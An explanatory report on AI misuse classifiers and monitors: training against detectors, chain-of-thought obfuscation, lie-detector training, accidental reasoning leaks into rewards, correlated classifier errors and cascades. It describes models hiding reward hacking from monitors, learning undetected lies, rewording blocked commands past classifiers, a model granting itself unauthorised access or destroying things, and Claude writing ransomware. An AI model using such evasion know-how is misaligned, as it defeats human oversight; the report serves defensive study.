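Users can adapt to a classifier while the model behind it stays the same, but the model can also adapt if a company uses the classifier's flags to train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program or another model) gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If the company subtracts reward whenever the classifier flags an attempt, the model learns to avoid flags.

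A model can avoid flags by giving up the unsafe behaviour, or by keeping it and dropping only the signs that the detector relies on. As with blocks, the company can't tell from a falling number of flags which has happened. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Cundy and Gleave (2025) quote in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

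Blocking stops one action without changing the model, whereas a penalty in training can affect every later answer, including answers that no detector will score. Training also gives the model far more attempts to evade the detector than an attacker who risks losing their account would get.

### Choosing a model that passes, or training one until it does

In 2025, the researcher Matt MacDermott argued that using a test to choose between models is very different from using it to train one. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises MacDermott's example, in which a developer has a list of ideas for training a model. Only 10% of the ideas would produce an aligned model, meaning one that really pursues what the developer intended. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

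Suppose the developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, tests it, and discards it if it fails. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. A passing model therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and the developer would have to train five or six models on average to get one that passes.

Suppose the developer instead penalizes the model for failing the test during training. MacDermott assumes the test is easy to get around, so a misaligned model that fails needs only a small change to pass. Training is likely to produce that change. If nearly every misaligned model ends up passing, then passing is almost no evidence of alignment, and the chance of alignment falls back to about 10%.

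There are cases in between. This table keeps the share of aligned models that pass at 90%.

| Share of misaligned models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is aligned |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

The fall to 10% depends on hiding being easier to learn than behaving well. The general rule is

odds of alignment after a pass = odds of alignment before the test × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass).

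Training against the test tends to push the last factor towards 1, but it may also raise the odds of alignment before the test. If the penalty made 60% of models aligned and the test worthless, the developer would have a 60% chance of getting an aligned model, compared with 50% from selecting. But the developer could not tell from the test whether the true figure was 60% or 10%.

One objection to selection is that MacDermott's numbers are too favourable. If only 1% of the ideas produce aligned models, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, then a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A developer can raise that chance by combining tests. Seven tests of that quality would raise it to about 56%, and in the original example a second test would raise it from 50% to 90%. These figures hold only if the tests are independent, meaning that a misaligned model that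 passes one is no more likely than other misaligned models to pass the next. Independence is hard to achieve when the same people build all the tests.

The example also assumes that the developer draws each new idea at random. Real developers look at why a model failed, change something and try again, keeping the changes that improve the score. This is a slow form of training in which the developer, rather than an algorithm, makes the adjustments. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) warns that frequent iteration against an evaluation could have a similar effect to training on it directly. Selection still puts much less pressure on the model, because a developer can do only a few complete training runs, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the model continually.

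### Penalising what a model writes while it reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. This text is useful for monitoring because a model that is about to cheat often writes that it will. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when training penalises such statements. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes how they trained a model on coding tasks where it could make the tests pass without writing the program they were meant to check. A second model read the reasoning for signs of this cheating, known as reward hacking. The trained model kept cheating but stopped making it obvious in its reasoning.

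Baker and colleagues deliberately let the monitor in this experiment read the model's reasoning but not its actions, such as its edits to the code, to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning. Josh Levy objected that this made hiding the easiest option, because the model had to change only what it wrote about the cheating. If the monitor had read everything, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising both the reasoning and the actions. The experiment shows that the danger is real, but a company with a better monitor might face it less often. In a later Anthropic experiment, a model trained against monitors of both its output and its reasoning did not manage to use its reasoning to evade them.

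*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) suggests why some experiments find hidden reasoning and others don't. The paper separates the reward for the model's final output from the reward for its written reasoning, and examines whether the same reasoning can honestly earn both.

| Relation between the two rewards | Example | Predicted effect on monitoring |
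|---|---|---|
| In conflict | The output earns reward through cheating, but writing about cheating loses reward | Gets worse |
| Orthogonal | The reasoning earns reward for being in capital letters | Stays the same |
| Aligned | The reasoning earns reward for sound steps, which also improve the answer | Improves |

A model that must write in capital letters can still plan openly to cheat, but one that must avoid any mention of cheating can't, because the plan itself would mention it. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this distinction on two tasks and found that monitoring got much worse only when the rewards conflicted in this way. Conflicting rewards were also harder to train on, which may be why some earlier experiments didn't find models hiding their plans.

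In one task, the model had to keep track of a series of coin flips. A penalty for long reasoning led it to use abbreviations that a monitor could no longer interpret with confidence. A company might add such a penalty just to save money, without thinking of it as training against a detector.

The scheme assumes that a model's reasoning starts out transparent and that the model needs to write down the important steps. Both assumptions are less certain for short tasks, where a model may be able to work out how to cheat without writing anything.

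Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't fully protect it either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that training on outputs alone can make the reasoning less informative. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. And because the reasoning comes before the answer, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, in which case training reinforces both. The paper proposes two ways to reduce the problem, but a company still can't assume that the evidence it gets from the reasoning is completely unaffected by training.

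### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave studied a detector that uses a model's internal activity instead of its text. They made about 65,000 examples in which a user asks a question that the model can answer from its instructions. Each example has a truthful reply and one that contradicts the instructions. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the instructions record that the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children.

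Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. The labels simulated a company with cheap reviewers, who prefer a pleasant lie to an awkward truth, and expensive reviewers, who check a reply only if the detector flags it. A truthful reply scored 1, an undetected lie scored 2, and a detected lie scored −1.

If the detector catches a fraction *t* of lies, a lie chosen at random is worth 2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t* on average. Telling the truth is worth 1, so a random lie is worth less than the truth on average whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. A model that couldn't tell which lies would get through should therefore learn to be honest even with a fairly poor detector.

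In fact, the detector had to be much better than that. Cundy and Gleave used two training methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies during training and gets a reward for each. In DPO, it learns from fixed pairs of replies, so it can't experiment. Once the catch rate fell below roughly 70–75%, the models trained with GRPO lied more than 85% of the time. They had learned to tell the lies that the detector missed. DPO models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates. These are three of the trained models:

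| Training method | Detector's catch rate | Replies that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Honesty also depended on how far training allowed the model to move from its starting point. GRPO includes a penalty for replies that an earlier, more honest version of the model would be unlikely to give. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying down towards zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of replies were undetected lies, and at the weakest setting the model wrote nearly the same evasive sentence every time.

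These results are a reason not to reuse a blocking classifier's threshold in training. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would suit a blocking classifier, the detector caught about 68% of lies, and training could produce a dishonest model. At 1%, it caught about 91%, and models stayed mostly honest even with a weaker penalty. Developers can tolerate more false alarms in training because those don't deny any user an answer.

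The detector was still partly useful after training. The dishonest models' replies mostly scored just below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught many of them, with more false alarms. So a company that has trained a model against a detector at one threshold might still learn something from the detector's raw scores, though it shouldn't expect to catch as large a share of dishonest replies as before.

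The experiment used small models that already had training in honesty. The detector always measured the original model's activity as it processed the new model's replies, so training could get past the detector only by changing the wording of those replies. If the detector had measured the model being trained, training could also have changed that model's internal activity. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a later study from the same organisation, FAR.AI, found both kinds of change in a coding task, but strong enough penalties again produced honest models.

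Cundy and Gleave recommend training with a lie detector only if it catches more than 90% of lies, and keeping other monitors out of training to check whether the model has adapted. They also expect that more capable models may learn to evade the detector from fewer examples, so catching 90% of lies may not be enough for those models.

### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

AI companies have also accidentally trained on written reasoning. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the code that calculates rewards read the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and some science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it was uncertain how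 much the error had changed the models' reasoning.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that an earlier error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. It argues that someone could probably have found the larger error by reading 100 random examples of what the graders received. A sample of 100 would almost certainly include an affected episode if 8% of episodes were affected, but the chance would be only about 1% for an error that affected 0.01%.

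Redwood suggests a test that works on a larger scale. The developer changes only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching these errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later built a system to search its past training runs for this kind of error, and found that some of its graders had also been reading the reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models.

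OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done much damage. Its graders gave about the same rewards whether or not they could read the reasoning. OpenAI also measured how easily a monitor could tell from a model's reasoning what the model was doing, and this stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on this measure, but it did not do so for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

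Redwood Research mostly agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these measurements to detect. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader had lowered the reward only in those. That would be 15 in every million episodes, which would barely change the average reward. Over a large enough training run, these penalties might still teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed this or some other worrying statement at perhaps 3%.

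The comparison between graders has a similar limit. Graders that can't read the reasoning may disagree with each other 3% of the time because of small differences in their instructions. If reading the reasoning changed another 1% of scores, OpenAI might not notice. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens (pieces of text), in which case 1% of the affected episodes would come to 1.5 billion tokens. That is a lot of training, even if a tiny share of the total.

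OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately trained on reasoning, and nearly all of them exposed more samples than the accidents had. OpenAI tested for several changes in the reasoning and found none. This is good evidence about the properties it tested, but a model might stop mentioning a rare bad motive before its general style changes. Losing those mentions would probably matter less for stopping a harmful action than for finding out whether the model has bad motives at all, because a model that needs to plan the action in writing would still reveal it.

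The problem has continued. Webull reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report estimated that reasoning had leaked into rewards in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic aims to reduce this to below 0.1%. The share of episodes is only a rough guide to the damage, because an error that penalises the most revealing statements in a few episodes could matter more than one that occurs in many episodes but has no consistent effect on the reward.

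Redwood Research also warns against focusing only on these accidents. New models often train on text from older ones, so they can inherit reasoning that looks cleaner than it should. This inheritance and the effects of training on outputs may together do more to make reasoning uninformative than the errors companies have disclosed.

### Training on some detectors and keeping others back

A company could respond by never training on any detector, but that rule would be hard to apply consistently. Ordinary training already rewards answers that look good to a human or an AI judge, and the judge is an imperfect detector of bad answers. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on a model's internal activity.

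Bronson Schoen replied that it is important to keep a detector that was not used in training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the internal activity. But if the developer trains on the internal activity and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, there may be no way left to check whether it has. Nanda answered that internal activity is a large category, and that one way of reading it may keep working after another has failed.

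The essay concludes that developers should use some detectors in training and reserve others for evaluation. A good score on a detector used in training is poor evidence that a model is aligned, because a misaligned model would probably score well too. A reserved detector can still find the problem if it doesn't miss the same cases. Nanda suggests, for example, keeping one detector of internal activity fixed throughout training, then building a new one afterwards. Updating the first detector every hundred steps would be more worrying, because the model would have to keep adapting until its internal activity was hard to read with any detector of that type.

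Anthropic describes a version of this division, in which it uses its monitors and audits to find problems but not directly for training. When it finds a problem, it builds a separate, simple test that reproduces the problem and uses that test to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source.

During early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself access it shouldn't have had or destroyed things to get around an obstacle. Anthropic used new training tasks to correct this behaviour, and deliberately made them unlike its evaluations. The tasks rewarded the model only for avoiding the bad behaviour, not for completing the work, so the training gave the model no incentive to do the same thing more discreetly. In Kaufmann and colleagues' terms, this removes the conflict between rewards.

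Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors still influence training indirectly, because it acts on what they find. Each such decision makes a reserved detector slightly less useful, because repeated selection based on a detector's results resembles training against it. A company that wants a trustworthy final check should therefore keep at least one detector that it rarely consults.

A detector can fail even when the model was never trained against it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses probes, which are simple detectors fitted to a model's internal activity. In one earlier study, after a model was trained without using the probes, they ranked a deceptive example above an honest one only about 38% of the time on unfamiliar material, compared with 50% for guessing.

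The paper argues that some of these failures may come from how researchers fit the probes. If they fit a probe only on cases where the model was supposed to give the true answer and did, the probe can't distinguish "this is true" from "this is the answer I was told to give". The two differ only when someone tells the model to lie. In one comparison, two probes both scored perfectly on ordinary examples, but on the same deceptive examples, one ranked 8% of the pairs correctly and the other 99%. A company should therefore test a reserved detector on known cases of the behaviour it is meant to find before relying on it.

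### When does a block become training pressure?

A classifier that blocks a model's actions after release doesn't by itself change the model. But if the same classifier also blocks actions during reinforcement learning, it affects the reward even without a penalty for being caught, because an agent that can't finish a task doesn't get the reward for finishing it.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task. Working honestly succeeds 60% of the time, and a forbidden shortcut always succeeds unless the classifier blocks it. The classifier blocks 90% of obvious shortcuts but only 30% of disguised ones.

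| What the agent does | Average reward with a blocking classifier | Average reward with a silent monitoring classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes an obvious shortcut | 0.1 | 1 |
| Takes a disguised shortcut | 0.7 | 1 |

Training with the blocking classifier discourages obvious shortcuts but favours disguised ones. Training with the silent classifier gives the agent no reason to disguise anything, but it rewards every kind of shortcut. The better solution is to use the silent classifier's record to find and fix the flaw in the task, so that the shortcut no longer earns reward. Anthropic says this is the right response to reward hacking that it detects during training.

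A company may also train a later model on records of real sessions. Leaving out the blocked sessions seems safer than penalising them, but it still changes which unsafe behaviour the new model learns from. Suppose 1,000 sessions include 90 with obvious unsafe behaviour and 10 with subtle unsafe behaviour, and the classifier blocks 90% of the obvious cases and 10% of the subtle ones. Discarding the blocked sessions leaves 9 of each. The unsafe share of the data falls from 10% to about 2%, but subtle cases rise from a tenth of the unsafe examples to half. The same classifier will also score the remaining data as cleaner than it is.

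*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having a model describe what went wrong in the flagged cases and turn that into a principle. The company could then train on examples that follow the principle. This gives the new model a reason to avoid related behaviour that the classifier would have missed. Whether it works better than a simple penalty is still largely an open question.

An agent can also adapt within a single session, without any training. If it learns why the classifier blocked an action, as it can in Claude Code's auto mode, it can try something else. Often this is what the user wants. An agent that learns it isn't allowed to delete a folder may ask for permission or find a way to finish without deleting anything. But the explanation may also help it present the same action in a form the classifier won't block.

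Some of Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments used in-context reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by reading its earlier attempts and their rewards while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. So conflicting rewards may be a problem even when nobody is training the model. Anthropic found that its training monitor was robust to a single rewrite of a flagged transcript, but less robust to repeated rewrites guided by the monitor's stated reasons.

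A company can reduce this risk by telling the agent which permission it lacks without repeating the classifier's full reasoning, and by limiting retries, as it would for a human attacker. It can also have a separate monitor compare the blocked action with the agent's next action, to distinguish an agent that asks the user for permission from one that renames the command and runs it again, even if both finish the task.

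What the agent learned normally disappears when the session ends. But if the company later trains on successful sessions, the next model may learn to copy the renamed command. Excluding every session that contains a block would prevent this, but it would also discard the best examples of agents accepting a refusal and finding a permitted way to do the work. Someone would have to separate those examples from the evasions, and the classifier that let the renamed command through can't be relied on to do it.

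## Does a second classifier catch what the first one misses?

A second classifier could recognise the renamed command, provided it doesn't make the same mistake as the first. Suppose two classifiers each catch 90% of harmful requests, and the company acts whenever either one flags a request. If their errors are independent, the second catches 90% of what the first missed, and only 1% of harmful requests get past both. If the second catches only a fifth of what the first missed, 8% get past both, which is hardly better than the 10% that get past one classifier alone.

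To find out which is closer to the truth, the company can have both classifiers score the same harmful cases, then compare the share that both missed with the product of their separate miss rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation. If the separate miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, then

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

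When *ρ* is zero, only the product remains. The 8% in the example corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.78. Even then, the second classifier catches a few requests that the first one missed.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested classifiers that check an agent's actions before they take effect, using 560 actions that should be blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. Yang also tested a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for suspicious patterns. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions, but the rules and one of the language models both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. That 1.3% represents only seven missed actions, so the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

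Fixed rules are very different from a language model, which probably explains the result, but that difference doesn't guarantee that they will catch what the models miss. The rules missed 53% of a set of cases about cloud computing, which they weren't written for. Updating them for such cases cut their overall miss rate by a fifth. But when Yang combined the rules with any three of the language models, the update didn't help, because those models already caught all the extra cases the updated rules caught. A classifier's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to a combination.

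### Two ways to get the comparison wrong

Two classifiers that flag different things may just be making different mistakes. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) ran two detectors on 1.5 million messages to find users who mistreated chatbots. Both detectors flagged only about 7% of the messages that at least one of them flagged. But most of the flags were false alarms, including about 65% of those the detectors agreed on. Someone has to label the cases to learn whether one classifier catches what the other misses.

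Labelling only the flagged cases can also mislead. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals they catch twice, and a company could similarly estimate the number of harmful requests from how many both classifiers catch. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful requests and each classifier catches 900. If their errors are independent, both catch 810 of the same requests, and the estimate is 900 × 900 / 810 = 1,000, which is correct. But if both miss the same 80 requests, they catch 880 in common and the estimate falls to about 920. At least one classifier caught 920 requests, so the company would wrongly conclude that nothing had got past both.

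### Seven classifiers with the same weakness

The model is a first line of defence, because it refuses many harmful requests on its own. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tests how well classifiers catch the harmful requests that a model would answer. Karne tried 647 harmful requests from three public test sets, each in three wordings, on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. Four of the classifiers read the request's text, and three read the model's internal activity. Karne set each classifier to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts.

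Every classifier caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. For the wording that Gemma answered most often, the ratio of the first share to the second ranged from 1.1 to 6.4 across classifiers. The classifier with the highest ratio, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. Karne attributes this to the model and the classifiers all judging harm partly from wording, so a request that gets past one is more likely to get past the others.

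Karne then looked at 344 requests that Gemma refused in one wording and answered in another, and counted how many each combination of classifiers let through.

| What flags a request | False-positive rate | Let through, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 1% | 153 |
| Best single classifier, looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best pair, each with its own 1% threshold | 1.8% | 108 |
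| Best pair, if either flags | 1% | 163 |
| Best pair, using the average of their scores | 1% | 133 |
| Any of the seven | 1% | 184 |

Most of the large improvement in the third row comes from allowing the pair more false positives than a single classifier. When the pair is held to the same 1% false positive rate, both classifiers need stricter thresholds. Together they then let through more unsafe requests than the best classifier does alone, and using all seven lets through even more.

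Shared errors are only part of the reason. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed more requests together than they would have if their errors were independent, but by at most 23 of the 344. One pair missed 208 requests, exactly as many as independent errors would give, and still did much worse than its better member alone. On these requests, adding a weaker classifier used up false positives that the stronger one could have used to catch more.

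This shared limit makes sense for a company that blocks a request whenever any classifier flags it. A second classifier that flags requests without blocking them can have a looser threshold. One of Karne's classifiers, WildGuard, missed 177 of the 344 requests at a 1% false-positive rate but only 39 at 10%. However, the company could get the same improvement by adding a second threshold to WildGuard, and either way it would have to handle flags on a tenth of its harmless traffic.

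Retraining one classifier helped far more than combining seven. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard, one of the four that read text, on harmful and harmless requests in several wordings. It then caught 89% of the harmful requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%, in a test on requests not used in training. Its false-positive rate on ordinary prompts was still 1%. But on harmless prompts that contain a violent word, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, its false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. Another version lowered this to 4.8% and still caught 88% of the harmful requests.

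If Qwen3Guard were blocking requests, programmers would bear much of that cost, so a company might let the retrained version only flag at first.

### Some requests are hard for every classifier

Two classifiers can miss the same requests even if they have nothing in common. Suppose one harmful request in eight is hard to recognise, and each classifier misses 80% of the hard requests, independently of the other, and none of the easy ones. Each then misses 10% of all harmful requests, and 8% get past both, as in the example at the start.

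Real tests suggest that difficulty explains much of the overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against attacks. For pairs of safeguards without a dedicated safety classifier, adjusting for how easily an unprotected model produced each kind of harmful answer removed 71% of the association between their failures. Yang's estimates for pairs of language models ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses.

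A company can measure how much harm gets past both classifiers without knowing why they miss it, but it needs to know why to decide what to change. If they miss requests because the text reveals too little, another classifier that reads the same text probably won't help much, whoever makes it.

### What makes errors differ?

The easiest change is to use a model from another company, but this seems to achieve less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For *k* judges with an average correlation *ρ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

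*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*],

which comes to about 2.2 for these nine. However many similar judges Kohli added, the total could never exceed 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that changing the model family, the style of the prompt or the training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

Using a second classifier from a different model family helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online shops, measured an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If these figures held for two safety classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful requests, both would miss 5.8% of those requests if they came from the same family and 4.1% if they came from different families. But Yang found no clear advantage from mixing vendors. *Correlated Errors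 in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are both wrong, so better classifiers may also overlap more in what they miss.

Classifiers with the same design can perform very differently if their training data differs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One probe trained only on short prompts missed 88% of the harmful requests in long prompts. The same kind of probe missed 1.3% when its training included long prompts. Two classifiers trained only on short prompts would probably both have failed on long ones, even if different companies had built them.

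A second classifier can also use different inputs from the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic, compared a probe with separate text classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all of them had learned from similar data. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers.

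Karne's results for internal activity are less encouraging. The three classifiers that read it caught only 21–24% of the requests that Gemma answered most often, because Gemma's internal signs of harm were weaker for those requests. A classifier that reads a model's internal activity can therefore repeat the model's mistakes. So can a model asked to assess itself, since it uses the same weights for both tasks. Anthropic's probe also followed the answer as the model wrote it, whereas Karne's classifiers read only the request. This may explain some of the difference, since an answer can reveal harm that wasn't apparent from the request.

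Giving one classifier more information can help more than adding a second classifier. Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. A single classifier that read both together had two serious failures in 226,000 attempts by testers, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier pair. That is about half the rate, although two failures are too few to be sure. The input mattered even more in tests by Pramod and colleagues, where classifiers did well on planted instructions when they judged the agent's actions but not when they judged the conversation's content.

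*Magnet* (2026) finds that classifiers that check each session separately miss a harmful project when a user spreads it over several sessions, because no single session contains the goal. A classifier that reads the account's whole history can at least assess those sessions together.

Blocking and monitoring differ most in how much time they allow. In Pramod and colleagues' tests with planted instructions, agents took a median of only two messages to get from their first harmful commitment to completing the goal. A blocking classifier has to decide before the goal is completed, whereas a monitoring classifier can use later evidence, such as the user's next ten sessions or a complaint from a victim. That should make their errors differ more than a change of vendor would.

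### What does a second classifier cost?

Checking everything with a separate language model takes a lot of computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the computation required. A second classifier of that size would bring the increase to about 50%.

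A probe needs much less computation than a separate classifier because it reads internal activity that the protected model has already computed. In the 2025 tests, probes added almost no computation and performed about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2% of the main model's computation. But those tests used attacks aimed at other classifiers, so the probes might do worse against someone attacking them directly.

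A company can also save money by running the second classifier on a sample of traffic. If checking all traffic would add 25% to costs, checking a random 5% would add about 1.25%. That might be enough to measure how much the first classifier misses, but misses in the other 95% of traffic would go undiscovered.

A third way to save money is a cascade, in which a cheap first classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to a stronger one. If the first stage costs *C*₁ per request, the second costs *C*₂, and a fraction *f* of requests reach the second stage, the average cost is

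*C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂.

One version of Constitutional Classifiers++ had a first stage that used about a third as much compute as the second and sent about 10% of traffic on to it. On average, this version therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second stage on everything. The production version replaced the first stage with a probe, which sent on only 5.5% of traffic. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the production version would have refused 0.05% of requests.

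Kramár and colleagues used a different cascade at Google DeepMind. Their probe classifies the clear cases as harmless or harmful, and a language model classifies only the uncertain ones, less than 10% of the total. The cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone and cost about a fiftieth as much as the language model, though the margins of error were wide.

### Is a cascade one classifier or two?

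Unlike two classifiers that can each raise a flag on their own, a cascade requires both stages to flag a request before blocking it. Anthropic's version blocks a request only if the first stage passes it on to the next stage and the final score is high enough. The table again uses the million conversations with 100 harmful ones and a classifier with a catch rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and it assumes independent errors. In the cascade, a loose first stage with a catch rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 10% runs before this classifier.

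| Arrangement | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations caught |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 90 | 9,999 |
| Two such classifiers, if either flags | 99 | 19,898 |
| Two such classifiers, only if both flag | 81 | 100 |
| Cascade with a loose first stage | 88 | 1,000 |

In a cascade, the second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms, but it can't catch anything the first stage missed. The first stage also clears some harmless requests that the second would have wrongly flagged. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is why their cascades sometimes did slightly better than the stronger classifier alone. They also warn that an attacker who can fool the weaker first stage avoids the stronger classifier entirely.

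So far there is little sign that this makes Anthropic's cascade easier to get past. The version that sent 10% of traffic to its second stage had five serious failures in 569,000 attempts, about the same rate as the single classifier that read requests and answers together. Expert testers outside the main programme eventually found ways past it, but this took substantial effort and automated tools. The production version averages both stages' scores, but only for requests its probe passes on.

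This report counts a cascade as one classifier because it makes a single decision about each request. About nine tenths of the traffic never reaches the second stage, so if the first stage consistently misses something, the second stage's records won't reveal it.

A company could partly fix this by sending a random 1% of the cleared requests to the second stage and only recording the scores. In the example where the cascade uses 0.43 times as much compute as running the second stage on everything, this would raise the figure to about 0.44. The second stage would then also monitor the first, but requests that both stages miss would still go undetected.

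## How do AI companies divide detection from blocking?

Anthropic has used separate classifiers for blocking and monitoring since at least May 2025. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes two sets of classifiers meant to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One set checks requests and answers during the conversation and blocks the dangerous ones. A more powerful set searches conversations afterwards for jailbreaks that got past the first.

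The offline classifiers can be more accurate because nobody is waiting for their results. They can still prevent harm if, as Anthropic expected, someone building such a weapon needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. In an earlier public test, 339 people got past the blocking classifiers on the first of eight questions. Only four got answers to all eight, and each of them needed an estimated 33 hours or more. A monitor that takes a day to notice a jailbreak could therefore still cut off most of the help. The report acknowledges that the protection is weaker when an attacker needs only a little help.

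In its broader account of its safeguards, Anthropic describes running several classifiers at once and using them for both detection and enforcement, so it doesn't separate the two as a general rule. Whether a classifier's score leads to blocking depends on the system.

| System | What it reads | When it runs | Who sees the result | Does its score block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's safeguards | The conversation | During the conversation | The user, through a notice | Yes |
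| Claude's self-assessment | The conversation, including the answer | After each answer | Anthropic | No |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Before an action takes effect | The agent, and the user after repeated blocks | Yes |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents | Everything the agent read, wrote and did | Afterwards | OpenAI's staff | No |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | A business customer's traffic over a period | Afterwards | The customer | No |

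### How Claude assesses its own conversations

Anthropic has used self-assessment since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how high a priority it is for human review and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

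凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes two examples that Anthropic published. In one, a user says they are preparing a security exercise and asks for a script that encrypts a folder. They then ask Claude to make it delete the original files, leave a ransom note and spread to other computers. Claude writes the script, but in a separate assessment it classes the conversation as ransomware, records that it didn't refuse, and assigns the highest priority, 10. In the other, Claude refuses but still gives the conversation a 5. The user never sees the assessment, and it doesn't appear in the rest of the conversation.

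The ransomware example shows how the same model can allow a request and then flag it. The first request looked fairly ordinary, but by the end of the conversation Claude has enough context to detect where the requests were leading. This doesn't explain why Claude wrote the final version, but a model can evidently answer a request that it would rate as dangerous if asked directly for a rating.

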